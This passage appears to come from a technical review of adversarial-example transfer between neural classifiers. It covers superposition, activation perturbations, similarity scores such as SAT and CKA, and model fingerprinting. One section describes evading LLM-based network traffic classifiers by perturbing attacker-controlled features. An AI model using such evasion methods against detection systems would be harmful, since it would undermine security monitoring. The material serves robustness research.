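The replication trained its networks for longer and used a stronger search, which probably explains most of the differences. Adding classes also makes the task harder, but one comparison in the table largely avoids this problem. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. The replication's figures were 18.7% and 70.5%.

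### Why rotation makes no difference

Suppose a second network is a copy of the first, except that every encoder and decoder direction has been turned by the same rotation Q. Its best perturbation is

(QWₑ)ᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Rotation preserves the angles between directions, and the perturbation depends only on their lengths and angles. If the three directions in the example turn by 90°, they become (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The input (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) now produces different activations, but the readings are still 0.92, 0.56 and 1.00. The two networks in fact give the same scores for every input, so they share all their adversarial examples.

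A different arrangement of the same features can prevent transfer. Suppose another network uses v₃ = (0.6, −0.8) and leaves v₁ and v₂ as they were. It also identifies each feature that appears alone. Its readings for (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) are 0.92, 0.24 and 0.36, so it correctly chooses class 1. To push this network from class 1 to class 3, the best change lowers feature 2 instead of raising it.

### How the data fixes the arrangement

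Features that often appear together would often interfere, so Stevinson and colleagues expected training to arrange them in a way that limits this. If so, correlations in the data should lead separately trained networks to similar arrangements. They tested this with three kinds of data:

- independent inputs
- inputs in pairs, where the two classes in a pair become active together
- inputs in a ring, where neighbouring classes tend to be active together.

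They trained ten networks on each kind of data from different random starting weights. For each of the 45 pairs of networks, they correlated the cosines between class directions in one network with those in the other, then tested how often adversarial examples transferred. The similarity figures below are for 6 classes in 2 dimensions.

| Data | Similarity of arrangement | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
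| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The replication found the same order for both measures, though the sizes differed for the paired and ring data. It also found that features appearing together do not always move apart. When the networks had too few dimensions, paired features often collapsed onto nearly the same direction.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that shared arrangements cause transfer, because Stevinson and colleagues changed the arrangement and the transfer rate changed with it. But the correlations also changed the inputs. In the ring data, classes close to the true one are often active too, so a typical input may lie nearer to a decision boundary. Testing all three groups of networks on the same inputs would separate the two effects.

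### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers from scratch, with a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. They used a ResNet-50 instead for STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled images.

For each successful PGD example, the test compared two numbers for every class. The first was the change in the class's score that the input gradient predicts for the perturbation. The second was w_c·(w_t − w_s), where w_c, w_t and w_s are the final-layer weights for that class, the target class and the original class. If interference shapes the attack, the two numbers should correlate across classes. In one case, a perturbation that changed the prediction from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the weights.

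The table gives the average correlation at a budget of 2/255. It leaves out the source and target classes, because the search acts on those directly.

| Dataset | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 (ResNet-50) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

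Low accuracy does not explain the trend, although the narrowest CIFAR-10 transformers were only 58.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 89.3% for the widest. ResNet-50 networks stayed above 94% on CIFAR-10 at every width, and their correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

Some of the trend probably follows from the number of dimensions. The two sets of numbers agree whenever the attack moves the activations along w_t − w_s. Pushes in random directions that raise the target's lead have an average cosine with w_t − w_s of 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten, so the correlation would tend to fall as width increases even if the pushes were random.

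The same pattern appeared without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, which penalises large weights, in CIFAR-10 transformers with 384 activations. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in those activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

However, narrowing the layer hardly changed how easily the networks were fooled. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 11.5% with 2 dimensions and 13.8% with 10. As a share of clean accuracy, the narrower network did slightly better, at 20% compared with 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these results that vulnerability is not just due to reduced capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did fall as the layer narrowed. But the results suggest that interference between class directions affects the form of the perturbations much more than their success.

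This fits Stevinson and colleagues' own caveat that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The earlier two-pixel example had no superposition, because it had two dimensions for its two features, but the classifier was still easy to fool.

Stevinson and colleagues do not report transfer rates for the image classifiers, so their evidence on whether shared representations explain transfer between these classifiers is indirect. Networks with different starting weights arranged their class directions similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, and placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together.

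Other researchers could now measure transfer directly, using the 80 transformers in Second Look Research's public release, *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*. The networks were trained to replicate the image experiments, with five for each setting, and their clean accuracy is close to the original's at most widths. The release does not include results on interference or transfer.

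### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used a toy network from Elhage and colleagues that compresses 100 features into 20 activations and then reconstructs them. Superposition increases as features become rarer, so they trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature was present in the data, from 10% to 100% of the time.

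Gorton and Lewis then looked for changes to the input, each a tenth of its length, that increased the reconstruction error. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, but they argue that this should make the networks look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are active.

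They also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension in networks trained on equally sparse data. In one comparison, the ordinary network had twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. But many adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too. For example, the two arrangements above both represent three features in the same number of dimensions, but they have different weak points.

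Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition in a real network or change it directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. They trained these on the activations of ResNet-18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

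Another possible explanation is that the activations vary along fewer dimensions, which makes them easier to reconstruct. In Stevinson and colleagues' weight-decay experiment, fewer dimensions coincided with more interference. Reconstruction error alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Gorton and Lewis also found that, in the network's last stage, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did. They expected such an increase if an attack works by combining many interfering features. However, FGSM examples activated only 2% more features than clean images did in that stage.

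*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives evidence against a simple link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. It estimates the number of features in a layer from the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations, and counts the layer as having superposition when this estimate exceeds its number of dimensions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features when the task was complex or the network small. On simple tasks, when the network had spare capacity, it increased the number of features while making the network more robust. Robustness can therefore improve without a reduction in superposition, perhaps because the features become better arranged or because something else was causing the vulnerability.

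### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) compares adversarial perturbations of a network's input with perturbations added directly to its activations. It reports that input perturbations transfer readily between networks, while activation perturbations transfer only when the networks' internal geometries are aligned.

The proof uses rotated copies, like the one described earlier. Suppose a network computes H activations φ(x) and the output w·φ(x). A copy rotates the activations at random and rotates w to match. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input changes both outputs equally.

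Adding the same vector to the activations affects the two networks differently. On the original network, the vector of length ε that raises the output most points along w and raises it by ε‖w‖. On the copy, that vector changes the output by ε‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. For a random rotation, cos θ averages zero and is typically about 1/√H in size, where H is the number of activations. With 512 activations, the vector typically has about 4% of its original effect, and half the time it lowers the output.

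In the three-feature example, adding (−0.4, 0.8) to the activations raises class 3's lead over class 1 by 0.8, but adding the same vector in the copy rotated by 90° leaves that lead unchanged.

Separately trained networks differ by more than a rotation, and in many layers, rotating the activations changes the network's output because a ReLU acts on each one separately. The paper's experiment on image classifiers therefore usefully supplements the proof. Activation perturbations were as successful as well-known input attacks at fooling the network they were made on, but they failed to transfer to other classifiers. The paper reports the same contrast in language models, where aligning the internal representations restored transfer.

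This result is compatible with Stevinson and colleagues' account. An input perturbation depends on how the network's scores respond to its input, while an activation perturbation also depends on the coordinates the network uses internally. Two networks can therefore use different coordinates and still be vulnerable to the same input perturbations.

For the same reason, adversarial examples can transfer between networks whose class directions are arranged differently. Suppose we double the first activation in the three-feature network and halve the decoder weights applied to it. Every score stays the same, so every adversarial example still works, but the cosine between the decoder's directions for classes 1 and 3 falls from 0.6 to 0.35. Similar arrangements in both the encoder and the decoder are sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

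### How this account relates to the others

The superposition account offers a reason why gradients align, so it does not compete with gradient alignment as an explanation of transfer. In a linear bottleneck, the interference between features determines the input gradient, so networks with similar feature arrangements have aligned gradients and similarly oriented decision boundaries. The two arrangements in the example differ only in the direction of feature 3, but their gradients for a change from class 1 to class 3 have a cosine similarity of −0.33.

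However, a linear bottleneck cannot explain transfer that depends on curved boundaries. The gradients of Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks were nearly perpendicular to each other, but large untargeted perturbations still transferred between the networks.

The superposition account also overlaps with explanations based on non-robust features, since in both, similar training data makes networks similar, but the two differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, a fragile feature is a real pattern in the data that predicts the class. In the superposition account, an adversarial change can work through a feature that does not predict the target class, as with feature 2 in the example. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction relates to the decision boundary.

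Giving a network more dimensions should make it more robust if its fragility comes from superposition, but should not help much if the fragility comes only from patterns in the data, because the network can still learn the same patterns. The toy networks behaved as the superposition explanation predicts, but the CIFAR-10 transformers remained about equally vulnerable at every width. That suggests other causes dominate there, although widening the last layer would not remove superposition from earlier layers.

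It is uncertain how far the toy results apply to large networks. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Some superposition is unavoidable in large classifiers, since a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations. Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to persist as networks grow, because larger networks also represent more features. But most features in a large network are unknown, so researchers can't calculate their interference as exactly as they can in a toy network.

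More accurate classifiers may also arrange their classes less similarly. When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained transformer to nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the class directions were evenly spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs. They think that networks develop similar arrangements because they have difficulty separating the same classes, and that this difficulty disappears when a network makes almost no mistakes. If the arrangement of class directions controls transfer, adversarial examples should transfer less well between these networks than between the less accurate ones trained from scratch. The different arrangements should matter little if shared patterns in the data are enough to produce transfer.

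## Judging how similar two models are from transfer between them

Each explanation of transfer attributes it to something two models share, such as nearby boundaries, fragile patterns in the data or the arrangement of features inside the network. A tester might therefore treat a high transfer rate as a sign that two models are alike. This method is attractive because it can be applied to any two classifiers with the same inputs and classes, however different they are inside.

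### A similarity score based on transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned this idea into a score called similarity by attack transferability, or SAT. To compare models A and B, they take the set X of images that both classify correctly. They make an adversarial example on each model for every image, then try each model's examples on the other:

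SAT(A, B) = log max(ε_s, 100 × (A's errors on B's examples + B's errors on A's examples) / (2|X|))

The logarithm is natural, and ε_s is a small constant that keeps the score finite when no examples transfer. The rest of the expression inside the logarithm is the average percentage of each model's adversarial examples that fool the other model. Suppose both models classify the same 1,000 images correctly, A's examples fool B on 300 of them, and B's fool A on 100. The average is 20%, and the score is log 20, or 3.00. The highest possible score is log 100, or 4.61.

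This average includes images on which the search failed to fool the source model, so it is not exactly a transfer rate. The difference is small for ordinary networks, because Hwang and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, which fools such networks on nearly every image. Averaging the two directions loses more information, because a pair with 20% transfer each way gets the same score as a pair with 40% one way and none the other.

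They give the PGD step size as 0.1. If this is on the same 0–1 scale as the pixels, one step is larger than the full range the budget allows, 0.063, so pixels would jump from one limit to the other. But the choice of attack seems to matter little for ranking pairs of models, since scores from PGD and AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98 on eight of the networks.

The main comparison covers 69 ImageNet classifiers and 5,000 validation images. All 69 are between 79% and 83% accurate, which limits the effect of differences in accuracy. Hwang and colleagues also trained or collected many versions of two architectures, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S, to see how much the score varies among models with the same architecture. The table converts their average scores back into percentages.

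| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or self-supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average across the 69 architectures is 2.73, or about 15%.

These percentages are geometric means, because they come from averages of logarithms. If one pair has a rate of 5% and another 45%, their average score corresponds to 15%, while their ordinary average is 25%, so the ordinary averages are probably somewhat higher than those in the table. The logarithm also makes differences between similar models look small. Hwang and colleagues conclude that starting weights and training settings hardly affect diversity, but for ResNet-50 the fall in score from 4.23 to 4.05 corresponds to 11 percentage points.

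Hwang and colleagues also conclude that designing a new architecture produces more diverse models than retraining an old one. The comparison is biased towards architecture because, as they acknowledge, the 69 networks also differ in their starting weights, their training settings and, in part, their training regimes. Training every architecture in the same way would show how much of the fall from 26% to 15% comes from design alone.

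### Which design choices matter

To find out which parts of a network's design matter, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components and trained a regression model to predict each pair's score from the components in which the two networks differed. They then shuffled one component at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layer and the input resolution mattered about as much as the normalisation, the activation function and the use of attention. Depthwise convolutions, which need less computation than standard ones, made little difference.

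Sorting the networks into ten groups by their scores surprisingly put ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, in the same group as Swin-T and several other transformers. The two networks both begin by cutting the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and they use the same normalisation and activation function. Designers tend to adopt these components together, so a regression on existing networks cannot reliably separate their effects. Separating them would require comparing pairs of networks that differ in only one component.

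Hwang and colleagues tested the score's practical value on ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes, so pairs with low scores should gain more. Across all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between score and gain was −0.32. The direction is as expected, but the score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the gains.

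Ensembles of five models reduced the average error by 12.6% when the models came from a single group, by 14.1% when they came from five different groups, and by 14.0% when they were chosen at random. Choosing models by the score therefore helps to avoid near-duplicates but is otherwise hardly better than choosing at random.

### Agreement between decision regions

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compare two models on the plane that passes through three randomly chosen images. Both models label 2,500 points on the plane, and the score is the share of points that get the same label, averaged over 500 planes. The method doesn't use adversarial examples.

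On CIFAR-10, two ResNet-18 networks with different starting weights agreed on 83.7% of points after ordinary training and 87.2% after sharpness-aware minimisation. Vision transformers agreed on 75.1%, and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention, agreed on 66.5%. Differences in accuracy probably explain some of this gap, since the ResNets were 95.3% accurate and the transformers 75.5%. Different convolutional designs had similar decision regions, while transformers, Mixers and fully connected networks differed from them and from one another.

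This method needs only labels, so gradient masking and weak searches do not affect it, but it examines a different part of the input space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a change in a direction unrelated to the plane would typically have only about 3% of its length within the plane. Two networks could therefore agree almost everywhere on these planes and still have different adversarial examples.

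Hwang and colleagues argue that their score takes less computation and is more stable. They calculate that comparing decision regions takes 4.9 times as much computation, but they count each PGD step as one pass through the network. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, and counting both lowers the ratio to about 2.5.

To test stability, they repeatedly compared ConvNeXt-T with Swin-T using different samples. With roughly equal computation, the standard deviation was 0.77 for their percentage score and 1.54 for agreement between regions. These figures are not enough to compare the two measures, because a measure that barely changed from one pair of models to another would also have a low standard deviation. A more useful comparison would divide each measure's sampling error by its spread across pairs.

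### Comparing internal activations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares what happens inside two networks. The tester passes the same N inputs through both and records the activations of one layer in each. This gives two tables, R and R′, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ × ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. The layers can have different numbers of neurons, because the formula depends only on which inputs each layer treats as similar. If each layer has a single neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons.

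Rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some of them changes it. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. Multiplying one neuron's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs, but the CKA between the two versions of the layer is 0.71.

CKA can also overstate how similar two networks are. In *a better index of similarity*, the researcher Haydn Jones gives a hypothetical example in which one network has a neuron that detects cats' ears and another has a neuron that detects cats' tails. Photographs of cats usually show both, so the two neurons are active on nearly the same images and CKA is high, even though the networks rely on different features.

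Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, address this with inverted images, made by the method that Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild their training sets. If the starting image is a toucan and the image to match is a cat, matching them in the network that relies on tails would produce a toucan with a cat's tail, and the other network's ear neuron would not respond to it. Across nine ImageNet architectures, average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower on inverted ones.

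Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether CKA predicts transfer between 20 convolutional networks for 14 types of attack. They found no consistent correlation. The most similar pair, SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5, had some of the lowest transfer for black-box attacks and for Carlini and Wagner's method. A version of CKA that compared only layers at similar depths did no better.

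They then trained a decision tree to predict the success of each transferred attack from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. The table shows how often its predictions were within one percentage point of the true value, and compares its squared error with that of always predicting the average.

| Attacks | Within one point | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 96% | 99% lower |
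| Black-box, untargeted | 74% | 95% lower |
| Carlini and Wagner, targeted | 91% | 98% lower |
| Carlini and Wagner, untargeted | 71% | 94% lower |
| PGD and FGSM, targeted | 4% | 6% higher |
| PGD and FGSM, untargeted | 1% | 19% higher |

The tree's good predictions may have little to do with similarity. The number of layers largely identifies each network, and because the test pairs were a random fifth of the data, most of the networks also appeared in its training pairs. The tree could have learned how each target usually responds. Holding out every pair that involves a given network would test this.

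The success rates also look doubtful. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method both stop close to the source's boundary, so their examples should rarely transfer. Yet Klause and Bunzel report average transfer rates of 92–93% for these methods, higher than the 87% average for attacks on the source. Untargeted PGD, which goes further past the boundary, has the lowest transfer rate, at 46%. We would expect this order if the figures recorded images that the target still classified correctly, but nothing in the study confirms that they do. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against CKA.

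Angell and colleagues (ICLR 2026) link the transfer of attacks between language models to the similarity of the models' internal representations.

### Similarity among robust networks

Jones and colleagues also found that networks with different architectures become more alike as they become more robust. Their title, "If you've trained one you've trained them all", expresses the stronger idea that robust training leads every architecture towards the same features. The overlap between robust and ordinary networks was asymmetric, which fits Springer and colleagues' earlier finding that slightly robust networks make better sources, because they rely on features that many other networks also use.

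In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) retested whether models' representations become more similar as robustness increases, using four similarity measures and three datasets. On ImageNet, all four measures rose with robustness. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only one of the four correlated significantly with robustness for ordinary images. With inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

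As robustness increased, though, two networks chose the same class for a smaller share of ordinary images. Some of this decline was to be expected, because robust networks are less accurate and two networks can be wrong in different ways. But on ImageNet, the networks' internal representations were more similar, by three of the four measures, on images where the networks disagreed than on images where they agreed.

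Klabunde and colleagues trace the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the internal representation into class scores. Retraining only that layer made the networks' predictions more alike. Two models can therefore have nearly the same representation but different decision boundaries, and transfer depends on the boundaries.

### Fingerprinting a model

Fingerprinting is a narrower test of whether someone derived one model from another. The owner of a classifier may suspect that a competitor has stolen it and altered it slightly. The owner can take a fingerprint from the finished model without affecting its accuracy, but has to build in a watermark during training.

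*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) compares the labels that the original and suspect classifiers give to points near the original's decision boundary. If most of the labels match, the suspect is probably a copy. The original's owner needs only the suspect's labels to run the test.

The distance of the points from the boundary matters, as a linear example shows. Suppose the owner's classifier is f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, a slightly altered copy has a constant of −2.1, and an unrelated classifier has a constant of −3. The table gives each classifier's score at points with different values of 3x₁ + 4x₂.

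| 3x₁ + 4x₂ | Owner | Altered copy | Unrelated classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 7.9 | 7 |

The copy labels the point closest to the boundary differently from the owner's classifier, so the owner would miss the theft by testing only that point. All three classifiers agree at the farthest point, so it can't distinguish the copy from the unrelated classifier. Only the middle point does. But an unrelated classifier with a constant of −1 would still match the owner's classifier at the middle point, so the owner needs points on both sides of the boundary and in many places along it.

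Cao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They altered classifiers in six ways, including fine-tuning and compression, and compared them with dozens of unrelated classifiers. They report that the method identified the altered versions without wrongly flagging the unrelated ones. Carlini and Wagner's search gave comparable results but took about 20 minutes to find one point on an ImageNet classifier. Cao and colleagues' search took 76 seconds and does not have to keep the change to the starting image small.

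Testing a fingerprinting method on dozens of unrelated classifiers is not enough to show that its rate of false accusations is very low. If it wrongly accuses none of 30, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence. Adding more fingerprint points does not solve this, because a model that happens to resemble the owner's will probably match on many points at once.

The hardest case is a substitute trained on the original's answers, because it starts from different weights and its boundary may lie some distance from the original's. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes "conferrable" examples for this case, which produce a chosen wrong label on the original and on substitutes derived from it, but not on independently trained models. To find them, the owner trains both substitutes and independent models, then searches for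 inputs on which the two groups' outputs differ most.

Ordinary transferable examples would be a poor test for copying because they often fool independent models too. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on two ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, adversarial examples made for one fooled the other about 69% of the time. An example that fools 19 of 20 substitutes and 18 of 20 independent models is almost useless as evidence of copying, while one that fools 15 substitutes and no independent models is much better, even though it transfers less often.

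Distillation, in which a new model learns from another's outputs, does seem to create similarities between the two models that adversarial examples could exploit. Somepalli and colleagues compared distilled networks with networks that had the same architecture and starting weights but were trained in the ordinary way. In almost every combination, the distilled network's decision regions agreed more with its teacher's than the ordinary network's did.

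Conferrable examples depend on the owner's choice of independent models. If none of these shares the original's architecture, the search may find examples that identify the architecture and would wrongly implicate anyone else who uses it. The comparison group should therefore include models with the same architecture, training method and, where possible, training data. A thief can defeat a fingerprint by moving the decision boundary, for example through adversarial training, or by withholding answers when the model's confidence is low.

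### High transfer between dissimilar models

A change can fool two models because both depend on an obvious difference between the classes. For example, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues fooled models with digits they had shifted towards another class's average, without using any model to compute the shift. A fragile target model will also misclassify examples from almost any source.

In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (July 2026), Li targeted seven language models that read a written description of a network connection and classified it as normal or as a type of attack. Li made the adversarial examples on three kinds of source model trained on public data, and changed only features that an attacker could control directly, such as the number of packets sent.

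| Source | Average success against language models |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.5% |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 50.1% |
| Small neural network | 49.6% |

The averages cover eight combinations of dataset and language model, and individual results varied more. On one dataset, adversarial examples built against the trees fooled Qwen3-8B 59.4% of the time, and those built against logistic regression 40.4%. But on average, examples built against a linear model with one weight per feature transferred as well as those built against hundreds of trees or a neural network. The success rate is therefore almost no help in judging which of the three sources a language model most resembles.

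On RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, transfer and ordinary agreement ranked the other models' similarity to the boosted trees in opposite orders. The trees gave the same answer as a conventional neural network on 84% of inputs, but their adversarial examples fooled it only 1.4% of the time. The trees agreed with the language models less often, on between 25% and 68% of inputs across all the datasets, but their examples on RT-IoT2022 fooled the language models 54% of the time on average.

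The size of the change had little effect. On the same dataset, the attack succeeded against the language models 46.6% of the time when each feature could move by 1% of its range and 58.3% when it could move by 50%. If the examples worked by crossing a boundary at some distance from the input, a limit 50 times as large should have raised the success rate much more. The language models may instead be sensitive to many numbers in the description changing at once. A greedy search that changed one feature at a time succeeded against them in only 0.5% of cases.

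The way the prompts displayed numbers could also contribute to the attacks' success. The altered counts kept their decimal places, so a prompt could contain a fractional number of packets. On another dataset, Li found that rounding had no measurable effect at the smallest budget but reduced success by 22–26% at budgets of 15% or more. Randomly changing the same features by the same amounts would show how much of the remaining success depends on the source model.

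The greedy search may be more useful than PGD for judging similarity because it exploits details of one source model. In ten tests on conventional classifiers, it beat PGD only once, when the target was another set of boosted trees that agreed with the source on 98% of inputs. The evidence is mixed, since greedy examples also fooled two fine-tuned language models about 57% of the time on that dataset. But it supports the principle behind conferrable examples, that transfer is more informative when an example fools few models.

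### Low transfer between similar models

Two models can have exactly the same decision boundary and still get a low similarity score. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 20 produces a copy that gives every input the same label as the original. But as in the earlier example of vanishing gradients, PGD with cross-entropy may leave images unchanged when run on the copy. If this happens for every image, while PGD succeeds on every image with the original, then the original's adversarial examples all fool the copy, but the copy's "examples" are unchanged images that fool neither model. The average transfer rate is 50%, which gives a SAT score of 3.91, lower than the 4.23 for separately trained ResNet-50 networks.

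A search can also fool the source model every time and still produce examples that rarely transfer. In the experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, OPS examples fooled the same targets more than ten times as often as PGD examples from the same source, so a low PGD transfer rate cannot show that two networks have few weaknesses in common. Hwang and colleagues found that several searches rank pairs of models in a similar order, which supports using the score to compare pairs, but not treating 15% as the amount two architectures share.

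Robust targets lower the score too. Hwang and colleagues compared five adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and got an average score of 3.15, or about 23%. They conclude that different methods of adversarial training change a model about as much as different ordinary training regimes do. But direct attacks on such networks also often fail. At 8/255, AutoAttack fools the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues on about half of the images that the network classifies correctly. If the five networks were as robust as that one, transferred examples would be nearly half as effective as direct ones, which suggests considerably more similarity than 23% does.

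### Controls for a claim of similarity

To interpret a transfer rate of, say, 40%, a tester needs to know the rates that the same search gives between models whose relationship is known. *ReSi*, a benchmark for measures of representational similarity, builds groups of models that are similar within each group and different across groups, then checks whether a measure can distinguish the groups. A tester can check transfer the same way, using fine-tuned copies of one model, models that differ only in their starting weights, and models with different architectures or training data.

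The tester has to rebuild this scale for each dataset and budget. When Hwang and colleagues compared a trained CIFAR-10 network with earlier versions of itself, the version from epoch 0, at the start of training, scored 2.84, or about 17%, which is higher than the average for two fully trained ImageNet architectures.

For any transfer rate, the tester should also attack both models directly and include a noise control. Several further checks matter when the rate is used to claim that two models are similar.

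- *An unrelated source.* Train a simple model, such as a logistic regression, on the same data and use it to attack the target. If its examples transfer as well as those from the model under study, the transfer is not evidence of a special resemblance.
- *A change made without a source.* Try a shift towards another class's average, at the same size, to measure the effect of obvious differences between the classes.
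- *The wrong labels.* Count how often both models give the same wrong label, which is stricter than counting errors. Hwang and colleagues found that this count correlates strongly with their score. The tester should compare it with the rate expected from the classes that each model tends to confuse.
- *Several trained copies.* Testing more images makes the rate for one pair of networks more precise, but it does not show how much the rate would change if someone trained the networks again. A claim about two architectures or two training methods needs several networks of each kind.
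- *A measure that uses no adversarial examples.* Compare the models' labels on ordinary images, their decision regions, or their activations on inverted images.

These measures can disagree even when all of them are correct, as they did for the robust networks that had similar representations but gave different answers. The tester therefore has to specify which kind of similarity they are claiming. The transfer rate under a strong search shows whether an attack on one model threatens another, even if the two models have nothing else in common. To tell whether someone copied a model, the tester needs adversarial examples that the two models share but that independent models with the same design and training data do not.
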